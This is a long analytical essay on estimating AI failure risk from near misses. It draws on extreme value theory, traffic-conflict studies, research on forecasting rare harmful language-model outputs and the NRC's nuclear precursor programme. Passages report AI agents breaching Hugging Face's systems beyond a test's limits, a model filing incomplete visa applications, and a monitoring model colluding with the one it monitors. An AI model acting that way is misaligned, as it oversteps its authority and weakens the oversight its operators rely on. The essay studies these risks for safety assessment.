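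Next, the analyst keeps only the most extreme values. The block method divides the record into equal periods, such as weeks, and keeps the worst value from each. The threshold method keeps every value beyond some high level, such as every incident in which an agent encrypted more than 2.5% of the files. If three incidents pass that level in one week, the block method keeps only the worst, while the threshold method keeps all three.

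The analyst then fits a curve to these values. For the worst values from each block, the curve is the generalised extreme value distribution:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

G(x) is the probability that the worst value in a block is no higher than x, and μ sets where the worst values are centred. For values beyond a threshold u, the curve is the generalised Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that a value that has passed u goes at least y further:

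P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale, σ, shows how spread out the extremes are, in the units of the measure. Doubling it doubles the typical distance beyond the threshold. The shape, ξ, shows how quickly extremes become rarer with distance. At a shape of zero, the second formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each further scale unit cuts the chance by the same factor, about 2.7. With a positive shape, each further unit cuts the chance by a smaller factor than the last. With a negative shape, the model gives no chance to anything beyond u + σ/|ξ|.

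The analyst doesn't need to know the distribution of ordinary events, because for a wide class of distributions, values beyond a high threshold approximately follow the generalised Pareto curve. *On maximum likelihood estimation of the extreme value index* cites proofs of this from 1974 and 1975. Raising the threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer observations. *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data* (2020) describes the compromise as using enough values for a precise estimate, but few enough that ordinary events don't distort it.

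Finally, the analyst extends the curve to the failure point. Suppose the threshold is 2.5% of files, the scale is 1.5 percentage points and the shape is zero. Failure at 10% is then (10 − 2.5)/1.5 = 5 scale units beyond the threshold, and the chance that an incident past the threshold gets that far is e^(−5), or 0.7%. A company with 200 such incidents a year should expect about 1.3 failures a year, even if it has never had one.

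### Predicting crashes from near-crashes

Time to collision is the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. Two cars 60 metres apart, each driving towards the other at 20 metres per second, have a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) says that researchers commonly treat anything below 1.5 seconds as critical.

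The extreme value formulas describe unusually large values, but a shorter time to collision is more dangerous. Analysts therefore put a minus sign in front of it. As a situation gets worse, the negated value rises from −1.5 towards 0, and a crash happens at 0.

*Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) compared predicted and observed crashes in a driving simulator. A hundred drivers overtook slower cars on a two-lane country road. They completed 1,287 overtakings and had nine head-on crashes. In 463 of the completed overtakings, the time to collision with the oncoming car was below 1.5 seconds. The researchers fitted the generalised extreme value distribution to these near-crashes, treating each overtaking as a block and leaving out the crashes. They let the location parameter μ depend on conditions such as the speed of the car in front, the curvature of the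 road and the driver's gender.

Under average conditions, the preferred model has μ = −0.989, σ = 0.362 and ξ = −0.217. The chance of a crash is then 1 − G(0), or 1.6%. Averaging over the actual mix of conditions gives 1.95%, because dangerous conditions raise the chance more than safe ones lower it. The observed rate was 1.91% (nine crashes out of 472 crashes and near-crashes).

| Head-on crashes per crash or near-crash | Estimate | 95% interval |
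|---|---|---|
| Predicted from near-crashes | 1.95% | 1.92% to 1.98% |
| Observed | 1.91% | 0.67% to 3.14% |

Nine crashes are too few to expect agreement this close, and the prediction is less precise than its interval suggests. Cavadas and colleagues calculated the interval from a million simulated overtakings, and its width matches the random error from that many draws, so it seems to leave out uncertainty about σ and ξ. The standard error of ξ was 0.041. Moving ξ two standard errors in each direction, with the other values fixed at their averages, gives predicted chances of 0.3% and 3.3%. This range exaggerates the uncertainty a little, since errors in σ and ξ partly offset each other.

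They also predicted crashes into the car being overtaken, using the time gap to that car. The predicted rate was 0.33% and the observed rate was 0.40%, but the latter was based on only two crashes. They had also chosen how to prepare the data partly by checking which version predicted better, so the test was not fully independent.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash predictions with police records from real roads. They simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds, using a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real driving, and fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the simulated near-crashes. When they fitted each run separately and averaged the results, the predictions for all five junctions fell within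 the 95% intervals around the police figures. At the junction with the most crashes, they predicted 4.25 crashes a year, compared with 2.67 in the police records (95% interval 1.15 to 5.25).

When they combined the five runs before fitting, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. The prediction for one junction was practically no crashes, although the police had recorded two there in three years. It was so low because the model treated anything closer than about a quarter of a second from a collision as impossible. The fitted curve had a threshold of −1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.42 and a shape of −0.33, so it ended at −1.5 + 0.42/0.33, or about −0.23 seconds.

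The intervals were also so wide that success was fairly easy. At another junction, the combined fit predicted 0.04 crashes a year, and the police had recorded 0.33. The prediction counted as a success because 0.33 fell within the interval of 0.01 to 1.86.

Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with a less realistic, standard simulator in which cars follow fixed rules, and the near-crashes it produced gave no meaningful predictions. The times to collision had several peaks instead of a smooth tail, and at four of the five junctions the estimated shape parameter was below −1, where the usual fitting method is unreliable. Earlier researchers had obtained good predictions from the same kind of simulator after adjusting it to traffic recorded at each site. An AI company that generates near misses on an artificial network would likewise have to check that they resemble real ones.

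### How much depends on the shape of the tail

In the encrypted files example, a shape of zero gave a 0.7% chance that an incident would reach the failure point. The table shows how this chance changes with the shape and with the distance from the threshold to the failure point.

| Distance from threshold to failure | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scale units | 7.8% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
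| 5 scale units | 0 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 scale units | 0 | 0.005% | 1.0% |

At five scale units, the company with 200 incidents a year should expect no failures, 1.3 or about 9, depending on the shape. People with different threat models might disagree about the shape. An advocate of the defence account could expect a negative shape, because alarms and staff would stop every agent before it got far. Someone who thinks defences occasionally fail completely could expect a positive shape.

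Fifty incidents would be too few to determine the shape parameter. About 4 of them should go more than two scale units beyond the threshold if the shape is −0.2, compared with 7 if it is 0 and 10 if it is 0.3. Chance could easily produce 4 or 10 when the expected number is 7. The three curves differ much more near the failure point, but few incidents come that close. Even with a shape of 0.3, only two or three of the 50 should go more than five scale units beyond the threshold.

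*Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (2018) gives the variance of the standard estimate of the shape as (1 + ξ)²/k, where k is the number of values beyond the threshold. With 50 values and a true shape of 0, the standard error is 1/√50, or 0.14. A 95% interval would then typically run from about −0.28 to 0.28, which corresponds to a chance of failure between zero and about 4%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 such values, or about 30,000 attempts if one in twenty passes the threshold.

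Small samples also tend to make the tail look too thin. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports simulations with 20 to 50 observations in which the standard method estimated the shape too low on average. It also estimated the scale too high, which partly offset this, but extrapolating far into the tail still tended to underestimate extreme events. *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) found that estimates of extreme values have more bias and more random error when the tail is fatter, which is also when extreme events are more likely.

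Lowering the threshold adds data, but it can make an estimate look more accurate than it is. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* found that, for earthquakes, the two ends of a 90% interval for the shape parameter gave tail probabilities that differed by a factor of 14. Including smaller earthquakes, for a total of 4,985, cut the parameter's standard error from 0.156 to 0.036. But most of the added data came from small earthquakes, which may not be a good guide to the largest ones.

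### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

Language models provide far more data than company networks, because testers can send them thousands of queries and measure how close each one came to producing a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these measurements to forecast failures too rare to appear in testing. It measures closeness by a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour being tested for. If a model would give dangerous instructions in one of every 10,000 replies to a query, the elicitation probability is 0.0001, even if the testers see only refusals.

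A model in public use receives many more queries than its developer can test, so its worst query will probably be worse than any in the test. To estimate how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that among the highest scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. On this scale the tail has a shape of zero. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the point where only one query in n scores higher, which is −(ln n + b)/a.

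Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Between those two points, the logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

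Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a language model write 100,000 queries. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because they could compute this without generating replies.

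The log-normal alternative fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ten. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
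| The same share, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other forecasts must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error in the probability was below 0.02, so many of these errors were between one tiny probability and another. The extreme value method underestimated the probability in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This difference matters because underestimates give developers false reassurance.

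The size of the evaluation set also mattered. With 100 test queries and 10,000 in deployment, the extreme value method did no better than the log-normal one (an error of 2.15 against 2.10). With 1,000 test queries, its error fell to 1.29, while the log-normal error barely moved. The log-normal method's estimates of the share of queries above a set probability got worse with more data, probably because the extra queries mostly helped it describe harmless ones.

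A harmful reply can become likely over many queries even when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 86%. A forecaster who looked only at the worst query would miss this risk.

The fixed sentence was the weakest part of the study, since a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword, and their forecasts for the worst query were wrong by only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But this test used 100 to 500 replies per query, which would take a lot of compute for large evaluation sets and is still too few to measure very small probabilities.

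Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to measure the probability of any harmful reply. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that refuses less often, and they sample replies from that version. A second model judges which replies are harmful. The researchers then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version:

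estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ (p_original / p_unsafe) × h.

Here k is the number of replies, and h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose one in 10,000 replies from the original model is harmful, compared with one in ten from the unsafe version, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce each harmful reply. Five hundred replies from the unsafe version would include about 50 harmful ones. Counting each as a thousandth of a reply gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the right answer of 0.0001. Five hundred replies from the original would probably include no harmful ones. In tests on five small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

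Angell and colleagues also showed how misleading a single reply per query can be. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely reply to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 replies per request. A small change in the wording of one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the probability of a harmful reply from another model, Phi-4, from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluation set with one wording of each request could therefore miss the worst queries.

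Angell and colleagues then predicted the worst case among new queries. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues because there were only about twice as many new queries as tested ones, and nearly all the new ones reworded requests that also appeared in the evaluation set. The formula also uses the observed distribution instead of a fitted tail, so it gives zero chance of exceeding any level that no tested query exceeded. The main advance is in measurement, and Angell and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use the resulting estimates in the extrapolation that Jones and colleagues developed. The measurement method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers usually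 can't use it on commercial models.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the extrapolation worked less well on messages from real users. They took messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to show a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

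They trace such errors to three causes. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make it too high or too low, depending on which way it bends. A rare kind of message that is missing from the evaluation set makes it too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from the same instructions, so their evaluation and deployment sets were probably more alike than two samples of real messages would be.

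### Assumptions and what breaks them

Extreme value theory assumes that the same process produces near misses and failures. But near-crashes can differ in kind from crashes, as they did in Liu and colleagues' simulation. Its machine-learning model was trained on many real near-crashes but few crashes. The model's near-crashes were realistic, but it produced crashes at a rate equivalent to 47,304 a year at one junction and none at two others. In AI systems, a rare kind of input can also cause failures that differ in kind from near misses. If one query in 10,000 contains a trick that defeats the safeguards, an evaluation set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such query, and its highest scores would then reflect only how the model handles ordinary queries. A million queries in deployment would contain about a hundred with the trick.

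Conditions also have to stay the same, or the analyst has to model how they change. Cavadas and colleagues could adjust for road curvature because their drivers had taken both gentle and sharp curves. Liu and colleagues simulated traffic at weekday morning rush-hour levels and scaled the result up to a full year, although roads are much emptier at night.

A new model version is a larger change. In the example of the encrypted files, with a shape of zero, suppose an upgrade lets agents encrypt another 4.5% of a company's files before anyone stops them. That is three scale units, so failures would become about 20 times as common. The shape can change as well. Schwarzer and Niekum show that developers can train a model to have a tail that is easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A developer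 therefore needs to refit the curve for each version, and near misses from the old version may be a poor guide to the new one.

The observations should be nearly independent too. A camera that measures time to collision ten times a second could record 30 very low values from one incident. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025) note in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* that the threshold method usually requires analysts to group such values. They preferred the block method, which keeps only the worst value from each encounter. AI testers face the same problem when they send 25 rewordings of one request or run the same agent repeatedly on one network. If 50 near misses come from ten separate causes, the standard error of the shape may be closer to 0.32 than to 0.14.

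Finally, the test has to resemble deployment. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often 12 models produced extremely long replies, and how often 10 of them repeated themselves. They avoided extrapolation by working towards the extreme in stages. If 10% of queries pass a first level, 10% of those pass a second and 10% of those pass a third, the chance of passing all three is 0.1%. Testers can estimate each 10% from a modest number of queries. But the results changed substantially when the queries came from a different distribution, so the researchers warn against reading the probabilities as estimates for real use. Working in stages also means causing the failure on purpose, which is harmless for a long reply but not for an attack on a real network.

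Adversarial users are the hardest case because they read the model's refusals and adjust their next attempt, so they can quickly reach queries that would almost never appear in a random sample. They also share prompts that work. A prompt that one user in a billion would have written by chance can reach thousands of people within a day, and then the analyst's estimate of its rarity no longer applies. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. They suggest that developers could keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as new queries arrive. This would detect a gradual change in how people use the model, but it may be too slow when someone publishes a working attack.

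## Weighting each near miss by its chance of becoming a failure

Extreme value theory needs many near misses measured on one scale, such as seconds to collision. Nuclear power plants have few serious near misses, and these have little in common. For example, a storm may cut the power lines, a valve may stick open, or an operator may shut off the wrong pump. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts these events on a common scale by estimating how likely each one was to end in damage to the reactor's core. This estimate is called the event's conditional failure probability, and an event with a high enough estimate is called a precursor. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) describes the estimate as the remaining distance to core damage, expressed as a probability.

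### How the NRC rates an event

The programme began in 1979 (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). Part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had melted that year, and the NRC wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same thing.

Plants report a wide range of faults, and a contractor screens out about 85% of the reports. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the kinds of events that pass, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of an emergency cooling system.

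Analysts then run the remaining events through a risk model of the plant. The model starts from a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Some paths end in a safe shutdown and others in core damage. A separate diagram for each safety system breaks its failure down into failures of pumps, valves, power supplies and people, each with a probability.

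To rate an event, an analyst changes the model to match what happened and recalculates the chance of core damage. Under the NRC handbook *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the analyst usually sets a failed part to "TRUE", which makes its failure certain. If staff could have fixed the part in time, the analyst can instead use the chance that they would not have done so. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* also describes this practice.

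In what the NRC calls the failure memory approach, analysts assign a chance of failure even to parts that worked. A generator that started today might not start next time in the same circumstances. If analysts treated every success as certain, every near miss would have a zero probability of becoming a failure, because in each one something worked that prevented it.

Suppose a plant loses outside power, and core damage follows only if both backup generators fail and the staff can't restore power in time. Each generator fails 3% of the time, and the staff fail 10% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 0.00009. If one generator fails and the other works, the analyst replaces one 0.03 with 1, and the conditional probability of core damage is 0.003.

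In practice the failures may not be independent, because whatever stopped one generator, such as a careless repair, could stop the others. The NRC's handbook gives an example of three generators, each with a 2.7% chance of failing to keep running. Before anything goes wrong, the chance of losing all three at least partly through a shared cause is about 0.0001. Once one has failed, the chance of losing the other two in this way is 0.0039, 37 times as high. Independent failures of the other two would add only about 0.0007. The NRC doesn't lower the 0.0039 figure if the plant then tests the other two generators and finds nothing wrong, because it would expect most such tests to find nothing even if a small risk of shared failure existed.

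A fault can also be dangerous when nothing disturbs the plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes an oil leak from an emergency generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York, a condition that lasted 195 days. Analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A fault that raises a plant's yearly chance from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 and lasts half a year adds 1 in 100,000.

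NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* classes an event as a precursor if its chance of becoming a failure is at least one in a million, as an important precursor at one in ten thousand and as a significant precursor at one in a thousand. For disturbances such as reactor shutdowns, the lowest cut-off can be higher at some plants. In 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, with a probability of 6 in a million, did not count because that plant's cut-off was 18 in a million. A loss of outside power at a reactor in South Texas counted at 4 in a million.

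The worst precursors rank far above these. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) describes how, in June 1985, both main pumps supplying water to the steam generators were out of action at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators then cut off the emergency water supply by mistake, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The operators closed a second valve behind it, restored the emergency supply and brought the pressure down. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the lowest cut-off.

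### Two events out of 74

In 2024 plants filed 165 reports, and the screening removed 141. Eight of the remaining 24 described a total of nine precursors, because one report covered a fault that affected two reactors. The NRC identified a tenth through an inspection finding about a generator failure for which the plant had filed no report.

From 2015 to 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors. Two of them were important, both losses of outside power, and they accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each carried as much risk as 67 of the others.

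A forecaster who only counted precursors would therefore mostly track minor faults. Failures of emergency generators caused 16 precursors in the last three years of the decade, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history. Yet the NRC found no significant trend in total risk from precursors over the decade (p = 0.7).

Around 1980, precursors became more frequent while the estimated risk fell. Sattison reports 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979, or about 15 a year, and 58 in 1980 and 1981, or 29 a year. More reactors were running by then, which explains at least part of the rise. But the estimated frequency of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per thousand reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Sattison attributes the lower risk to more reliable systems, extra protection and weaker links between failures.

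The weighted total depends on very few events. If important precursors occur independently at an average rate of two a decade, a decade has a 14% chance of none and a 14% chance of four or more. With no important precursors and the other 72 unchanged, the total risk for 2015–2024 would have been about a third of the actual figure. With four, it would have been about 1.65 times the actual figure. Ten years is therefore too short a period for the weighted total to show whether plants became moderately safer.

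### Why adding the probabilities overstates risk

It is tempting to add up the conditional probabilities and treat the total as the number of accidents to expect. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, set out the reasoning. If Cᵢ is a condition that can lead to core damage, the expected number of accidents is

E = Σ P(Cᵢ) × P(core damage | Cᵢ).

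Analysts approximate the expected number of accidents by adding up the probability of an accident given each condition that occurred. They then divide by the number of reactor-years to get an accident rate. The approximation works if each path to an accident is counted only once, but a path can pass through several conditions, and a precursor programme may count it at each one.

Suppose two independent barriers stand between a disturbance and an accident. Barrier A fails 10% of the time and barrier B fails 1% of the time, so the true chance of an accident is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 per disturbance. Analysts assign a failure chance of 100% to a barrier that failed and the usual failure chance to a barrier that held. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 disturbances.

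| What happens | Expected number | Probability assigned to each | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both barriers hold | 891 | 0.001 | 0.89 |
| Only A fails | 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Only B fails | 9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Both fail | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| All disturbances | 1,000 | | 3.78 |

The expected number of accidents is one, but the probabilities add up to 3.78. Per disturbance, that is 0.0038 instead of 0.001.

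An analyst could reach the correct answer of one accident by multiplying the 1,000 disturbances by 0.001, the 100 failures of barrier A by 0.01, or the 10 failures of barrier B by 0.1, or by counting the accidents. Adding up all the conditional probabilities roughly sums these four results, so it gives nearly four times the right answer.

The same thing happens with more barriers. If a barrier fails with chance p, analysts assign it 1 when it fails and p when it holds. The average is

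p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = p(2 − p),

which is nearly 2p when p is small. With n independent barriers, the total is too high by the product of the factors (2 − pᵢ), which is close to 2ⁿ. Five reliable barriers would inflate it about 32-fold, and ten would inflate it about 1,000-fold.

The excess is much smaller if each barrier comes into play only after the previous one has failed, as when an agent must get past a password before it reaches anything with an alarm. With n barriers, the total is then too high by a factor of about n + 1. If barriers A and B were in sequence, the factor would be 2.89 instead of 3.78. With ten reliable barriers, it would be about 11 instead of about 1,000.

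The bias also distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose engineers add a third independent barrier, which fails 10% of the time. The true risk falls tenfold, but the total under the original method falls only about fivefold, since 0.1 × 1.9 is 0.19. A company that added barriers to its AI agents could therefore seem to have reduced its risk by less than it did.

The NRC's cut-offs remove part of the excess, because they exclude most events in which every barrier held. Wheatley and colleagues point out that the NRC also over-counted by giving the Three Mile Island accident a probability of 1. The relief valve that stuck open there could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have damaged the core.

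These problems affect the total but not each event's rating, so an analyst can still compare the conditional probabilities of two events to see which had less protection left.

### Estimates that count each path once

In *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) also showed that the sum overestimates how often severe core damage occurs. They proposed a Bayesian method, which updates an initial estimate using successes as well as failures. Suppose analysts start with an estimate for barrier A that carries as much weight as ten trials with one failure. If the barrier then holds 20 times in a row, its estimated chance of failure falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 30. Analysts could update their estimate for barrier B in the same way and multiply the two, which would count each observation only once.

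Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson proposed three other estimators. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares them with the simple sum, using American precursors from 1990 to 1993, to find out how much the sum overstates risk in practice. But nobody knows the true frequency of core damage, so the comparison shows only how much the estimates differ. Any judgement about which of them is biased has to come from theory.

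In the two-barrier example, counting events closer to the accident makes the estimate depend less on the risk model but increases its random error. In 1,000 disturbances, an analyst should see about 100 failures of barrier A. That count has a random error of about 10%, but the resulting estimate also depends on the assumed 1% failure rate of barrier B. Counting the 10 failures of barrier B gives a random error of about 30%, and the estimate depends on the assumed failure rate of barrier A. Counting accidents requires no assumption about either barrier, but only one accident is expected, so the random error is about 100%.

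Actual accidents provide a rough check on the models. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years (95% interval 1 to 10). Some modern plants' risk models give a rate of 1 per 100,000, which would predict only 0.15 such reactors over the same period. This doesn't prove the models wrong, since many of those reactor-years came from older or different designs. Three of the five reactors were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled them all, so they are not independent evidence. Wheatley and colleagues estimate from American precursors that the rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and is now below 1 per 10,000.

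### Rating the AI incidents of 2026

An analyst could try to rate near misses by AI agents in the same way. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, and an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The table lists barriers for each incident. Those in the last row are only candidates, since an outsider can't assume that each one was in place and working.

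| | Breach of Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Possible definition of failure | The company permanently loses important data | An applicant loses the chance to travel |
| Barriers that failed | The limits of the test, the agents' own restraint and some of Hugging Face's security | The model's own checking, and any human review before filing |
| Barriers that could still prevent failure | Staff at either company who could stop the agents, limits on what the agents could reach, and backups | Officials who could ask for the missing information, and applicants who could correct the forms |

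The NRC would next set the failed barriers to "TRUE" and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would fail too. Nobody can do this for AI incidents in a way that other analysts would accept.

One obstacle is that forecasters have not agreed on which failure they mean. An incomplete application might have a 10% chance of making someone miss a trip and almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. The breach could be far more likely to cause data loss than to lead to agents that nobody can shut down. The NRC avoids this problem by using core damage as the outcome for every event.

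Analysts also lack failure rates for the barriers. The NRC can put a generator's chance of failing to keep running at 2.7% because plants have used similar generators for decades and recorded their failures. No comparable record shows how often an engineer notices an agent in the wrong part of a network. Even if one existed, it might not apply to the next model, which could work faster or be better at hiding what it does.

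Shared causes are probably a bigger problem for AI than for generators. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, whatever leads the monitored copy to misbehave may also lead the monitor to approve. The NRC's example suggests that the failure of one barrier should greatly raise the estimated chance that similar barriers will fail, but the factor of 37 is specific to generators. Shared causes can also inflate the count of near misses. If one mistake in the model's instructions led to all 20 incomplete applications, an analyst who gave each a 10% probability and added them up would get two expected failures from a single near miss.

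Finally, a risk model has to include the important ways an accident could happen. The model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 21,730 basic events, such as the failure of one pump, and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Yet Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of American precursors from 2000 to 2010. Sattison argues that a precursor programme needs risk assessment mature enough for analysts to be confident they have identified the possible accident sequences, but AI risk assessment is not yet that mature.

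### Building a risk model for AI

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to supply part of what is missing by modelling particular scenarios, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and breaking each attack into steps. Experts then estimate how an AI model with given scores on two hacking benchmarks would change the chance of success and other parts of the scenario. A simulation combines their estimates into a range for the overall risk.

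Breaking an attack into steps would also let analysts rate near misses. Suppose experts give five successive steps success rates of 50%, 80%, 40%, 50% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. An attack that has not started has a 2.4% chance of succeeding. An attack that has completed three steps has a 15% chance, because only the last two steps remain. If the estimates for those two steps could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the chance could be anywhere from about 4% to 60%.

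Critics object that two benchmarks provide little evidence about many of the steps in an attack. A model's score on hacking puzzles doesn't measure how well it persuades an employee to reveal a password, or whether it can avoid being noticed by alert staff. The experts have to rely mostly on judgement for those steps, and the simulation can't make their judgements more accurate. Averaging the experts' answers also won't remove a mistake they all make, such as assuming that real networks are as easy to attack as test networks.

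The objection is a strong reason not to treat the result as a measured probability, but a weaker reason not to use the model to organise disagreement. When each step has an explicit figure, critics can say which one they think is wrong, and testers can work on the steps that affect the total most. For example, testers could replace a guess about the effect of alert staff with results from a defended network.

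Nuclear researchers have shown that a risk model can be useful without being very detailed. Ayoub and colleagues built a generic model of a common reactor type. The model has 249 basic events, while a typical industrial model has tens of thousands. Its results agreed well with those of detailed models, and the researchers recommend it for order-of-magnitude estimates. The NRC also uses broad bands for many events. Seven of the ten precursors in 2024 have only a "white" rating, which covers probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000.

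Analysts could sort AI incidents into similar tenfold bands. This would be enough to separate a break-in with one weak barrier left from a minor error with many left, though not to support a precise total. But AI analysts have little data on component failures and few detailed models to check their results against, whereas Ayoub and colleagues had both. For plants outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues had to convert scores on an international severity scale into conditional probabilities, and they call the results very imprecise. A severity scale for AI incidents would have the same weakness until analysts could check how often incidents at each level led to failure.

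People who disagree about the threat model also tend to disagree about the ratings. Suppose an agent gains administrator access to a company network before staff remove it. Someone who holds the skill account might put the chance of serious loss at 30%, while someone who holds the defence account might say 1%. If each then used their own rating as evidence for their account, their reasoning would be circular.

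They can avoid this by treating the ratings as predictions. If ten comparable and independent break-ins reach that point and none causes a serious loss, the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.70)¹⁰, or about 32 to 1 in favour of the defence account. If exactly one causes a serious loss, the ratio is about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the skill account, which hardly distinguishes the two accounts. If companies strengthen their defences after the first few break-ins, the later ones are no longer comparable because they test different barriers.

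## Scoring forecasters on near misses

Once forecasters give numerical estimates of AI risk, someone has to score those estimates against what happens. Some scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting what they believe, while others reward them for overstating or understating a risk.

### Scores for yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose a forecaster believes an AI agent has a 10% chance of taking over a company's network this year. The outcome counts as 1 if the takeover happens and 0 if it doesn't, and her penalty is the distance between her forecast and the outcome. If she reports 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. If she reports 0%, it is 0.10, so the rule rewards her for calling the takeover impossible even though she believes it could happen.

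A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Let S(F, y) be the penalty for forecast F when the outcome is y. The rule is proper if a person whose true belief is G can never expect a lower penalty by reporting something else:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F,

where E is the average over outcomes Y that follow G. Lerch and colleagues call the rule strictly proper if only the honest forecast reaches the minimum.

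The Brier score squares the distance between the forecast p and the outcome y:

Brier score = (p − y)².

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the US intelligence community used the Brier score to mark forecasts on more than 200 questions in a tournament that began in 2011. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is q and reports p, her expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero when she reports q. If she believes the probability is 10%, her expected penalty is 0.09 if she reports 10% and 0.10 if she reports 0%.

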